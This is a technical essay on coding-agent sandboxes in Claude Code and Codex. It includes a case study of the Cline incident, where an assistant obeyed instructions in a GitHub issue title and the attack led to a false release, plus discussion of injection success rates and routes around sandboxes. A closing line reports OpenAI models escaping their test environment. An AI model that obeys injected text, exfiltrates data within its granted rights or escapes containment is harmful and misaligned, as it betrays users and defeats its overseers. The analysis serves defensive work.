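Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it relied mainly on permission prompts. It could read files, but it asked the user before changing a file or running most commands, with exceptions for harmless ones such as `echo`. Anthropic warned in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that announced the sandbox, that people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

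With a sandbox, the user decides once what commands may reach, and the agent can then run most of them without asking. Anthropic reported that this cut permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage", but did not publish the number of users, the period, the kind of work or the method of counting. The figure is good evidence that the sandbox removed most interruptions for Anthropic's own staff, though other developers may see a different reduction. It doesn't support Anthropic's further claim that the sandbox reduces prompts safely, because it counts only prompts.

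OpenAI also cites approval fatigue as a reason for sandboxing, and adds that users no longer have to rely only on the agent's intentions. I think the second reason is better for a steerable program, because the kernel's limits hold whichever commands the model issues.

Codex uses its sandbox by default, while Claude Code's is off until the user turns it on. The security firm NCC Group compared these two agents and a third, Cursor, and noted that such differences can leave users with quite different levels of protection.

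### How bubblewrap builds the sandbox

Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a program that creates namespaces and starts another program inside them. *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI's notes accompanying the Codex source code, describes how Codex uses bubblewrap.

Bubblewrap gives the command its own user and process namespaces, then builds a view of the file system from mounts that make existing folders appear at chosen places without copying them. It first mounts the whole disk as read-only, then adds writable mounts for the folders that the command may change, and finally mounts certain paths inside those folders as read-only again. Codex also sets no_new_privs and installs a seccomp filter before the command starts.

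Suppose Ana's project is in /home/ana/app. With Codex's default settings, a command sees:

```
/                      read-only
/tmp                   writable
/home/ana/app          writable
/home/ana/app/.git     read-only
/home/ana/app/.codex   read-only
```

Landlock can't express this policy in a single layer, because its rules only add rights.

The exceptions matter because a command that could edit those files might get its own code run later without a sandbox. The .git folder can contain scripts that git runs automatically, and .codex contains settings for Codex itself. Committing also writes to .git, so Codex has to ask before it can commit Ana's work.

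If a protected file does not exist yet, a command could create it. Codex prevents this by mounting an empty device over the missing path. Claude Code puts an empty read-only file there and removes it after the command ends. If the session is killed first, the file stays and can prevent Claude Code from saving its settings.

Bubblewrap runs without administrator rights, but setting it up may require them. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts user namespaces by default, so an administrator has to install a security profile that lets bubblewrap create them.

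### Claude Code: a relay, a proxy and an optional filter

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders that the user has added. According to Anthropic, the commands can read almost the entire computer, including login keys. Users can deny access to particular files, but the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to protect.

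Inside the writable folders, Claude Code protects its own settings, shell startup files, editor settings, and the scripts and configuration in .git. It leaves the rest of .git writable, so the agent can usually commit without leaving the sandbox. Rules that grant write access cannot override these protections, and the user can remove them only by turning off all file restrictions.

The network side has more parts. Each command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside, and a proxy runs outside the sandbox. A relay program called socat carries traffic between the two:

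```
command -> relay -> local socket -> proxy -> server
```

The local socket is a UNIX socket with a path in the file system. A network namespace doesn't cut off such sockets, so the relay can use this one to get traffic out.

Claude Code sets environment variables that give programs the proxy's address. Tools such as curl and npm use them. Most database drivers don't, so these drivers can't connect even to a host that the user has allowed. UDP traffic can't leave the sandbox either.

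The proxy compares the hostname of each connection with the user's allowlist, which starts empty. In the ordinary permission modes, a command that tries to reach an unlisted host waits while the user decides. If the user chooses "Yes", the host stays open for the rest of the session, so a later test run can still reach a host approved for an installation. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, each command lists the extra hosts it needs, and the proxy opens them only while that command runs.

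The proxy also looks up an allowed hostname and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. Otherwise, a hostname that looked external could lead to a private service on Ana's machine.

UNIX sockets are also a risk because other services on the machine accept requests through them. The main example is Docker, which runs containers, since access to its socket effectively gives a program control of the host. Claude Code can block these connections with a seccomp filter that prevents commands from creating UNIX sockets. The filter can't read paths, so it can't allow one service and refuse another.

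This filter is optional, and some users may have to install it separately. Without it, the sandbox still starts but doesn't block UNIX sockets.

### Codex: file modes and a separate network switch

Codex has three main sandbox modes:

| Mode | What it permits |
|---|---|
| read-only | Codex can inspect files, but asks before it edits them or runs commands |
| workspace-write, the usual default | Codex can edit the project and run local commands |
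| danger-full-access | Codex runs commands without file or network restrictions |

Network access in workspace-write mode has its own setting, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes another setting for a proxy with domain rules, which has no effect while the network is off. A developer who wants to allow access to only one package registry has to change both settings. Turning on the network without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

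Zerobox, a tool built on Codex's sandbox code, includes the source of the seccomp filter as of May 2026. With the network off, the filter refuses 19 system calls outright, including those for connecting to a server and reading another process's memory. It lets the command create only UNIX sockets, which programs often use to talk to their own child processes. It allows every other call.

This is a list of forbidden calls, an approach the *seccomp(2)* manual advises against. But an allowlist like the browser renderer's would be impractical for a developer's shell, and bubblewrap separately limits access to files and the network. According to a comment in the code, the developers left one network call available because cargo clippy, a Rust code checker, needs it.

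Turning on the proxy reverses the rule for sockets. The command can then create internet sockets, because its network namespace leads only to a relay, but it can't create new UNIX sockets, which might let it bypass the relay.

The relay processes run under the same user account as the commands, so until a fix in April 2026, another process running under Ana's account might have been able to read or change a relay's memory. OpenAI's fix made the relays harder to inspect and added two memory-access calls to the filter.

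Codex used Landlock for file restrictions until March 2026, when OpenAI made bubblewrap the default. The older Landlock policy let commands read the entire disk but write only to /dev/null and the listed folders. Enforcement was best-effort. Codex continued if the kernel enforced only some of the rules and stopped with an error if it enforced none. The Landlock code remains as a fallback, only for policies it can enforce. It can't enforce a read-only folder inside a writable one, so a policy that includes one needs bubblewrap.

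Newer permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026, let users write finer rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives examples such as making the SSH key folder unreadable or hiding every file whose name ends in .env. When rules overlap, the one with the more specific path takes precedence.

### One test run through both sandboxes

Suppose Ana asks the agent to run her project's tests, and a hostile package has added a test. This test reads Ana's private SSH key and tries to send it to collect.example, a host she has never approved. In Claude Code, she has turned on the sandbox and lets sandboxed commands run without prompts, but Claude Code still asks about new hosts. In Codex, she uses the default settings.

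Both agents start the test command without asking, because it will run inside the sandbox. The hostile test then opens the key file, which the kernel allows in both products because the default policy makes the key readable.

Claude Code and Codex respond differently when the test tries to send the key. In Claude Code, if the test connects through the proxy, Claude Code asks Ana for permission because collect.example isn't on the list. If she refuses, the connection fails. If the test tries to connect directly, it fails because its network namespace has no route to the outside.

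In Codex, the seccomp filter blocks the test's request for an internet socket with the error "Operation not permitted". If the filter had allowed the call, the network namespace would still have stopped the connection. If Ana had turned on both the network and the proxy, the test could have created the socket, but the proxy would have refused the connection to the unlisted host.

| Attempt by the test | Claude Code | Codex |
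|---|---|---|
| Write a report in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change a startup file in Ana's home folder | Read-only mount refuses | Read-only mount refuses |
| Read Ana's SSH key | Allowed unless she has denied it | Allowed unless she has denied it |
| Contact an unlisted host through the proxy | Proxy holds the request while Ana decides | No proxy by default |
| Contact an unlisted host directly | Network namespace has no route | Seccomp filter refuses the socket |
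| Connect to Docker's local socket | Seccomp filter refuses, if installed | Seccomp filter refuses |

Anthropic stated in its announcement that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. Under the current default settings, a command can read the keys, so only the network restrictions can prevent the theft. In Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode, which skips most permission prompts, the proxy also allows unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. The hostile test could then send the key to collect.example from inside the sandbox.

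In either product, Ana can add a rule that makes the kernel block sandboxed commands from reading the SSH folder. This is worth doing even with the network closed. If the test printed the key, the harness would normally send the output to the model's provider, and the model could use the key in later actions, some of which may run outside the sandbox.

### What runs outside

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages are part of the harness and follow separate permission rules. The sandbox setting that makes a file unreadable to commands doesn't stop the built-in reading tool, and the proxy's allowlist doesn't limit the built-in web tool. To protect her SSH key, Ana has to restrict both shell commands and the built-in tools.

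Other programs that the harness starts, including hooks and local MCP servers, have all of Ana's rights. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. An MCP server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools, such as access to a database.

Codex's boundary is somewhat different. OpenAI says the sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands. MCP servers, connections to online apps, and tools that operate a browser or the desktop have their own controls.

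Both products also have ways to run a command outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command fails, Claude Code's model can request a retry without the sandbox. In manual mode, Ana sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow the retry, and in bypassPermissions mode it runs without a prompt. An existing permission rule can also approve the retry. For example, if Ana has told Claude Code always to allow curl, a common tool for web requests, curl can also run outside the sandbox.

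Users can turn off these retries. They can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests listing some Docker commands because Docker doesn't work inside it. Claude Code checks the whole command line, so an unlisted installation command can't run outside the sandbox just because it is combined with a listed Docker command. But a listed command runs with full access, and some of these commands take instructions from project files that the agent can edit.

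Codex normally sends approval requests to the user, who can have a reviewer agent handle eligible ones instead. The reviewer looks for signs of data theft, credential searches, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The reviewer examines only actions that need approval, so it doesn't see the hostile test reading Ana's key. It also relies on a model's judgement rather than a kernel check.

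Unless stricter settings apply, a project's settings file can list commands for Claude Code to run outside the sandbox. This is convenient for a team that shares its settings but less suitable for a repository from a stranger. An administrator can make Claude Code ignore project settings that loosen the sandbox. A developer can get the same effect for a session by using a startup option to turn off unsandboxed retries.

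### When the sandbox cannot start

If bubblewrap or another required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and then runs commands without a sandbox (Anthropic's documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, June 2026 version). The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

This is a more serious version of the best-effort problem with Landlock. A developer who misses the warning may let commands run with fewer approval prompts because they expect a sandbox to contain them. Anthropic recommends the stricter setting for organizations that require sandboxing, but individuals who run untrusted projects have the same reason to use it. Turning off unsandboxed retries isn't enough, because that setting only affects commands that fail in a working sandbox.

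Codex includes its own copy of bubblewrap for machines that don't have one. It warns at startup when it has to use this copy, or when bubblewrap can't create the namespaces it needs. Codex rejects policies that its fallback can't enforce. In proxy mode, it also won't proceed without a valid proxy to route traffic through.

Both products are harder to set up inside a container, which may block operations that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which exposes more information about other processes to the command. Anthropic warns that this mode considerably reduces security and should be used only when the outer container provides the necessary isolation.

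### What a hostname check misses

A proxy with an allowlist is more precise than a Landlock port rule because it can allow one server and refuse another on the same port. But an early version of Anthropic's sandbox package didn't properly enforce network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

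For an encrypted web connection, the client gives the proxy the destination host, and the proxy then relays encrypted data between the two. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so even when it works correctly, it can't identify which page a command requests, which account the command uses or what it uploads.

This makes broad domains a problem. If a developer allows github.com so that commands can download source code, the proxy can't distinguish those downloads from permitted misuse, such as uploading Ana's files to an attacker's project there.

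The proxy must also rely on the hostname the client gives. Where many sites share servers, a connection requested for an allowed site may reach a different one. Anthropic's documentation lists this technique, called domain fronting, among the sandbox's limits.

Codex's proxy has a related problem, another time-of-check to time-of-use race. It looks up a hostname and checks that the address isn't on a private network, but the hostname's address could change before the connection opens. OpenAI says the check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because complete protection would require connecting to the exact address that the proxy checked. It recommends lower-level network controls as an addition for users who expect hostile name servers.

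A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more. Organizations can supply their own, but programs in the sandbox have to trust its certificate, and the proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including passwords. Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but Anthropic added it to handle credentials, and the setting doesn't filter content.

### Confining the whole harness

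A user can put the entire agent in a sandbox instead of only its commands. The same limits then cover the built-in tools, hooks and local MCP servers, so the model can't get around a file restriction by switching from the shell to the built-in reading tool.

Günther Noack, a Landlock developer, wrote a script that confines a coding agent in this way. The script has to leave the model's server reachable, and a Landlock port rule can't limit connections to that server. A hostname proxy could narrow access to the provider's domain, but would still leave open the route used in the Claude Cowork theft.

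Another drawback of running the harness and its commands in one sandbox is that a hostile test may be able to read the harness's login details for the model's service. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

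The two approaches can work together, with an outer container limiting the harness and an inner sandbox putting tighter limits on each command. OpenAI's example container includes bubblewrap for the inner sandbox and a firewall that allows only listed destinations. The inner sandbox can keep the agent's credentials away from commands, and the outer container limits the tools that the inner sandbox doesn't cover.

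Willison has explored a different arrangement, which he calls an external sandbox. The agent runs outside the sandbox and sends code into it to run. This keeps the agent's credentials away from the code, but the agent's own tools still need separate limits.

Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime package can confine either the commands Claude Code runs or the entire Claude Code process. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a technical review of version 0.0.65, found that all commands managed by one process share the same network policy. Running agents with different network rights therefore requires a separate managing process for each set of rights.

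### Keeping credentials outside

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on a cloud server and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside it. The agent still needs to send changes to GitHub, so Anthropic put a proxy between the sandbox and GitHub.

Suppose Ana asks it to fix a login bug on a branch called fix-login. A branch is a separate line of changes to a project. When the agent pushes its work, the following happens:

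1. The git program in the sandbox sends the push to Anthropic's proxy, using a credential made only for that service.
2. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch.
3. If the push is for fix-login in Ana's repository, the proxy adds her real GitHub credential and forwards the request.
4. If the push is for another branch, the proxy refuses it.

A hostile program in the sandbox can steal the limited credential, but not Ana's real one. The proxy is a better control than a hostname rule because it checks what the request would do. This arrangement also resembles Hardy's use of capabilities, since the sandbox receives permission for one task instead of all of Ana's GitHub rights. But the proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base, because it holds the real credential and controls its use.

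The local version of Claude Code has a more general method called masking. A sandboxed command sees a placeholder instead of the real credential, and the proxy replaces the placeholder when the command contacts an allowed host. This requires the experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. For some services, replacing the placeholder is not enough. Requests to Amazon's cloud service, for example, carry a signature computed with the secret key, so the proxy has to sign the request again after inserting the real values.

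Masking keeps the credential out of the command's memory and logs, but a hostile command can still use it. If Ana's token allows her to delete a repository, a command that can contact GitHub's servers may be able to delete it too, because the proxy will add the token to the request. Unless the user specifies which hosts may receive each credential, the proxy can send the real value to any host on the general allowlist.

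OpenAI's cloud version of Codex instead runs in two phases. The setup phase can use secrets and the network to install dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This suits secrets needed only for installation, since the agent can't use them later.

The git proxy can restrict a push to the fix-login branch, but it can't determine whether the code is good or whether a file in the commit should have stayed private. If Ana's repository is public, a steered agent could publish private data from its sandbox by pushing it to that branch.

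## A coding assistant steered by an issue title: harm within the permitted rights

In February 2026, people who installed Cline, an open-source coding agent, received a release that its developers had not published. The attack probably began about three weeks earlier, when an automated assistant read the title of a public bug report and followed the instructions in it. Cline's developers had restricted what the assistant could do to their code, but the attacker needed very little beyond the rights the assistant already had.

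### What the assistant could do

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where users can open issues, which are public bug reports or requests. On 21 December 2025 they added an assistant to sort and answer new issues. It ran on GitHub Actions, which starts a temporary machine for each automated job. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that an issue from any GitHub user started the job and that the model could run shell commands.

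*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), written by the security researcher who reported the flaw, identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model could also edit files, search the web and fetch pages. The job copied each issue's title directly into the prompt, so a stranger's words appeared in the same text as the developers' instructions.

The developers limited the job's rights on GitHub. The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Those limits didn't cover the cache, where jobs store files to save time on later runs. Cline's nightly release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline, could read the same cache. Anyone who could run code in the assistant's job could therefore plant files that the release job would later run.

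### From the first report to the false release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again three times over the next five weeks, once by messaging the chief executive, and received nothing except a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had apparently used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched public records of GitHub activity and found a hostile issue from 28 January, which its author had closed and renamed within minutes. Bargury thinks the issue's author found the method in a public copy of Cline's repository, where Khan had tested his attack. Khan says in a statement in the AI Incident Database that he did not test on Cline's own repository.

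Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan noticed failures in the nightly release job that looked like tampering with the cache. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to him claiming to hold working credentials for publishing Cline. He passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token, but its developers had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

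SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token. The route Khan described is the likely explanation because it fits the hostile issue, the failed release jobs and the anonymous message, but the connection between the January issue and the February release remains an inference.

### Who was affected and what Cline changed

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added install script, which npm still ran by default at the time. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that the user had not asked for. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes because somebody had published it by hand instead of through Cline's usual automated process. Cline published a clean version about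 eight hours after 2.3.0. By then npm had counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Automated systems and repeat installations add to such counts, so the number of people affected is unknown but probably lower.

The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low, and Rizwan reports that nobody took any user data. Likhith considered the release more dangerous because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with wide access to the machine. The outcome was mild largely because of the script the attacker chose. Khan points out that the nightly job's tokens could also publish Cline's editor extension, which has passed five million installs. Cline replaced the extension's tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no false release of the extension.

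Rizwan lists these changes:

- Cline removed the assistant, and any successor will have read-only access and no shell.
- Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache.
- Cline publishes to npm only through an automated job that proves its identity, without a stored token.
- Developers who revoke a credential must test that it has stopped working.

Likhith found that Cline's earlier releases already came through an automated job of this kind. The stored token let the thief bypass that job.

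### Which steps a sandbox would have refused

Neither Rizwan nor Khan mentions a kernel sandbox around the assistant's commands. Suppose there had been one:

| Step | Right it relied on | Would the sandbox have refused it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | Any GitHub account | No, this happens on GitHub |
| The model follows the title | None | No, this happens on the model provider's server |
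| The assistant installs a package | The assistant's shell | Only if the policy blocked the download or the installer |
| The package's code plants files in the cache | Every job's access to the cache | Only if the policy blocked the cache service |
| The release job runs the planted files | The release job's access to the cache | No, this happens in another job |
| The planted files take the publishing tokens | The release job's access to its secrets | No, this happens in another job |
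| Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 | A valid npm token | No, this happens on npm |

The first four steps used rights that GitHub or Cline had granted. The attack crossed a boundary at the fifth step, when files from a job that strangers could start ran inside a job that could publish software. Cline's developers had meant to keep the two jobs separate, which is why they gave the assistant's job so few rights on GitHub, but nothing enforced that separation in the cache. The last step also crossed a boundary, because only Cline had the right to publish Cline, but the registry could check only whether the token was valid.

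*Agent Sandbox Security Is a Suggestion* (Crosley, 2026) argues that the attack neither escaped a sandbox nor escalated permissions. It is right about the sandbox, but the claim about permissions is too strong. Although each check along the way passed, someone who could only open an issue ended up able to publish a release, a right that nobody had meant to give them.

A sandbox whose policy blocked either the package installation or access to the cache would have stopped the attack. Crosley notes that sorting issues requires reading them and adding labels, so a policy written for that job could have blocked both. A policy written for a general coding assistant would probably have allowed the installation, because such assistants routinely install packages. Restricting network access to GitHub might not have helped, since Bargury's records show that the hostile package came from GitHub.

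### A repository and one permitted site

The same problem appears in a smaller setting with no cache or release job. Suppose Ana's agent may read and write the repository in /home/ana/app and contact one code-hosting site, code.example. The kernel and a proxy enforce this policy without error. The repository contains a customer list that Ana uses for testing. The agent reads a comment in which a stranger has hidden instructions.

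| Effect the stranger might want | Result |
|---|---|
| Read Ana's login keys | Refused |
| Change a startup file in her home folder | Refused |
| Send a file to collect.example | Refused |
| Stop another of Ana's programs | Refused |
| Read passwords stored in the repository | Allowed |
| Delete work that Ana has not saved elsewhere | Allowed |
| Add a back door and weaken the test that would catch it | Allowed |
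| Fetch more code from code.example and run it in the sandbox | Allowed |
| Upload the customer list to the stranger's project on code.example | Allowed |

The last row follows directly from the policy. Let P be the policy, f any file in the repository and m any message. Then:

read(f) ∈ P for every f, and send(code.example, m) ∈ P for every m.

The policy puts no condition on m, so m may be the contents of the customer list. Ana's ordinary work also requires the agent to read a file and send data to code.example, as when it changes a source file and uploads the result. The stranger needs a place on the site to receive the list, but can open an account there and put an upload credential in the hidden instructions.

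Ana could move the list out of the repository, which would protect that file and nothing else. She could cut off the site while the agent reads untrusted text, or split the task into stages with different rights. Another approach is to check where data goes as well as which operations a program may perform. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime for agents that does this. It attaches labels to data and requires two separate approvals before anything leaves. In simplified form:

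A transfer goes ahead ⇔ the agent may perform the operation, and the data may go to that recipient.

To meet the second condition, the recipient must have clearance for the data's labels, or a person must approve that one transfer. If Ana's customer list carried a "private" label and each project on code.example counted as a separate recipient, the runtime would refuse the upload even though the agent may read the list and contact the site. The data must also meet a minimum level of integrity, so that a stranger's text isn't treated as trusted input just because the recipient is cleared for secrets.

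Zhang's tests recorded no unauthorized effects, but they covered only 33 tasks and 42 runs with real models, and he does not present the results as general rates. The runtime isn't a kernel sandbox and controls only data that passes through it. Zhang doesn't claim that it stops hostile text from changing a model's plan. Labels also can't distinguish a bug fix from a back door, because both are written to the same repository.

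### How often models follow injected text

The allowed rows in Ana's table would matter less if models almost never obeyed instructions from a stranger. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly measured how often models obey them, and the results depend heavily on the test.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the attacker one place to put text, such as a code comment, an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model performed a specified harmful action and then concealed the action when it gave its final answer.

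Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind Cline's assistant, and in 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.51%) than against agents that use other tools (4.82%). Although Opus 4.5 had the best result of any model, participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates understate how often models took the harmful action. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1 to 3% of attempts, and many of these weren't counted as successes because the model's final answer revealed the attack. In an unattended job like Cline's, such an answer may come too late to help.

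Models have improved since then, at least on Gray Swan's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July figures for attackers allowed up to 15 attempts. They succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the models Anthropic released in September, reports further improvement.

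Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A zero success rate in one test may also not hold in another. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported in June an attack success rate in coding of 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for its newest models, against an attacker who adapted over 200 attempts per scenario. The increase from zero to 2.09% probably reflects a harder test rather than a weaker model, though the two figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

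Most of these later figures come from Anthropic, whose models also do best in them. Gray Swan designed the main benchmark, which makes the comparison more credible. But it also gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models, so newer models may have been trained against similar ones. New attacks are a better test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds of the competition between January and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest against complete agent products, which should better reflect what users face.

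### What a low rate means when an attacker can retry

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, an attacker would need 347 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That isn't many, since opening an issue is free. A test with no successes can also miss a low success rate. Willison reported 720 attempts on Anthropic's coding tool, all of which failed, but if the true rate were 0.3%, that result would still occur about one time in nine.

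Real attempts are not independent, though, and the published figures let us check how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These rates are much higher than the competition's 0.5% because they come from attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. The other rows use figures from VentureBeat and Schneier on Security.

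| Model and date | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, February 2026 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

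The formula overestimates the chance of success in every row, most of all for long runs of attempts, probably because p is an average over easy and hard targets. If attempts succeeded 47% of the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, the average would still be 4.7%, but even 100 attempts would produce a success in only about 10% of scenarios. The formula is therefore unsuitable for estimating an attacker's chance against a particular agent. The measured rates still rise considerably with more attempts, to well over half in two of the tests.

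The average success rate can also greatly understate the risk from a prepared attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked once, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time, even on the more robust models, including Claude and GPT. An attacker can practise in private, discard the failures and send the target only a text that has worked. If each use has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five uses succeeds is 97%, again assuming independence. Attacks can also work on models other than the one they first beat. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

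Khan's experience fits this. In the competition, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.5 than against any of the other 12 models, yet it followed the instructions in his text in every test on his copy of Cline's repository. He doesn't give the number of tests, but he had found text that worked, while the competition's average includes a great many attempts that had no chance of working.

Defences added around a model face the same difficulty. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted to eight defences bypassed them about half the time.

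### Whether a kernel boundary makes an agent immune

Repeated attempts don't weaken a kernel rule. If the kernel refuses to open Ana's login keys on the first attempt, it also refuses on the thousandth. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enforces filesystem boundaries that prompt injection cannot bypass?* (2026) makes this argument for OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents. OpenShell restricts files with Landlock and fixes the rules when it creates the sandbox, so no instruction the agent follows can change them. NVIDIA concludes that the file boundary is "architecturally immune to prompt injection".

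Crosley answers that the most dangerous attacks don't need to get past a boundary. A shell, web access and permission to write files are together enough to steal data. He calls this kind of permitted misuse "authorized misuse", and his main example is the Cline case.

The two claims concern different guarantees. NVIDIA's is the access guarantee, applied to files: the effects E(c) of any code c stay within the policy P, so it doesn't matter which code an injection makes the agent run. Crosley's claim is about what P contains:

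For some c, E(c) ⊆ P and E(c) harms the user.

Ana's sandbox stops the stranger from reading her login keys, however often the agent obeys the stranger's instructions. It doesn't protect her customer list, which the stranger can get if the agent obeys once. "Immune to prompt injection" is therefore accurate only for the keys, and someone who hears the phrase could wrongly conclude that the customer list is safe too.

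Even for files, NVIDIA's claim depends on the kernel making every check it should, and the claim doesn't cover file operations that Landlock has no rule for. Within those limits it is sound, but the more modest claim on the same page, that the sandbox reduces the damage an injection can do, describes the product better.

Crosley also lists kernel enforcement among the kinds of sandbox that researchers have bypassed. This need not contradict NVIDIA, because the check in that case covered only the usual way of starting a program, on the assumption that there was no other. Landlock's file rules apply to whichever program tries to open the file. Crosley relies on kernel file rules, on a Mac, to protect his keys from his own agent.

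His broader point, that the worst attacks stay within granted rights, is plausible but hard to measure. In the competition, the harmful actions were all closely related to the agent's task, such as adding a back door while fixing a bug. The results show that such attacks work, but the organizers chose the actions, so we can't infer what share of real attacks take this form. In the Cline case, the assistant had a shell that it didn't need for sorting issues, and removing it would have stopped the attack at the third step, so the case isn't evidence that sandboxes are useless against permitted misuse. Ana's problem is harder because her agent needs every right that the stranger would use.

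## Trusted programs outside the sandbox that act on what comes out of it

Ana's agent has to write to her project, and programs outside the sandbox then read what it wrote. Her editor, git and her company's build server all have rights that the agent lacks, and all of them may run commands they find in project files. How much a steered agent can do therefore depends on both the sandbox policy and what these programs do in response to its output.

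### From the policy to its reach

Let P be the policy, as before. For any set of effects X, let T(X) be the effects that programs outside the sandbox can produce in response to X. Applying T repeatedly gives the sandbox's reach:

```
R₀       = P
Rₙ₊₁     = Rₙ ∪ T(Rₙ)
Reach(P) = R₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …
```

The step is repeated because one outside program's action can trigger another's. The repetition ends when a round adds no new effects, and the result, Reach(P), is the closure of P under T. The confined code can still directly cause only the effects in P, so the access guarantee holds, but the harm that can follow is limited only by Reach(P).

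Suppose the policy lets the agent change anything in /home/ana/app and gives it no network access:

| Round | What the agent can now bring about | Outside program responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes to any file in the project | None |
| 1 | Any command with Ana's rights | Her editor, which runs a task from a project file when she opens the project |
| 2 | Any command with the build server's rights | The build server, which runs what Ana's account sends to the company's repository |
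| 3 | A false release of the company's software | The package registry, which accepts the build server's token |

Docker's *Workspace trust*, part of the manual for its agent sandboxes, warns about both editor settings, which can start tasks when somebody opens a project, and build-server settings, which take effect when somebody pushes them. If the agent can't write the editor's task file, it can't use that file to reach Ana's account. Round 2 is harder to prevent, because Ana may push the agent's changes to the build settings herself.

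The same calculation works for a network service. Suppose a sandbox allows one connection, to packages.example, a server in Ana's company that keeps copies of public packages. When the server lacks a package, it fetches it from the public registry, so round 1 adds downloads of any package published there, including hostile ones. If the server also accepts uploads, the agent can leave files for agents in other sandboxes. If a flaw in the server lets a client choose which address the server contacts, round 1 includes every address the server can reach.

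In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got beyond their test environment through a package service that had the internet access their sandbox lacked, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

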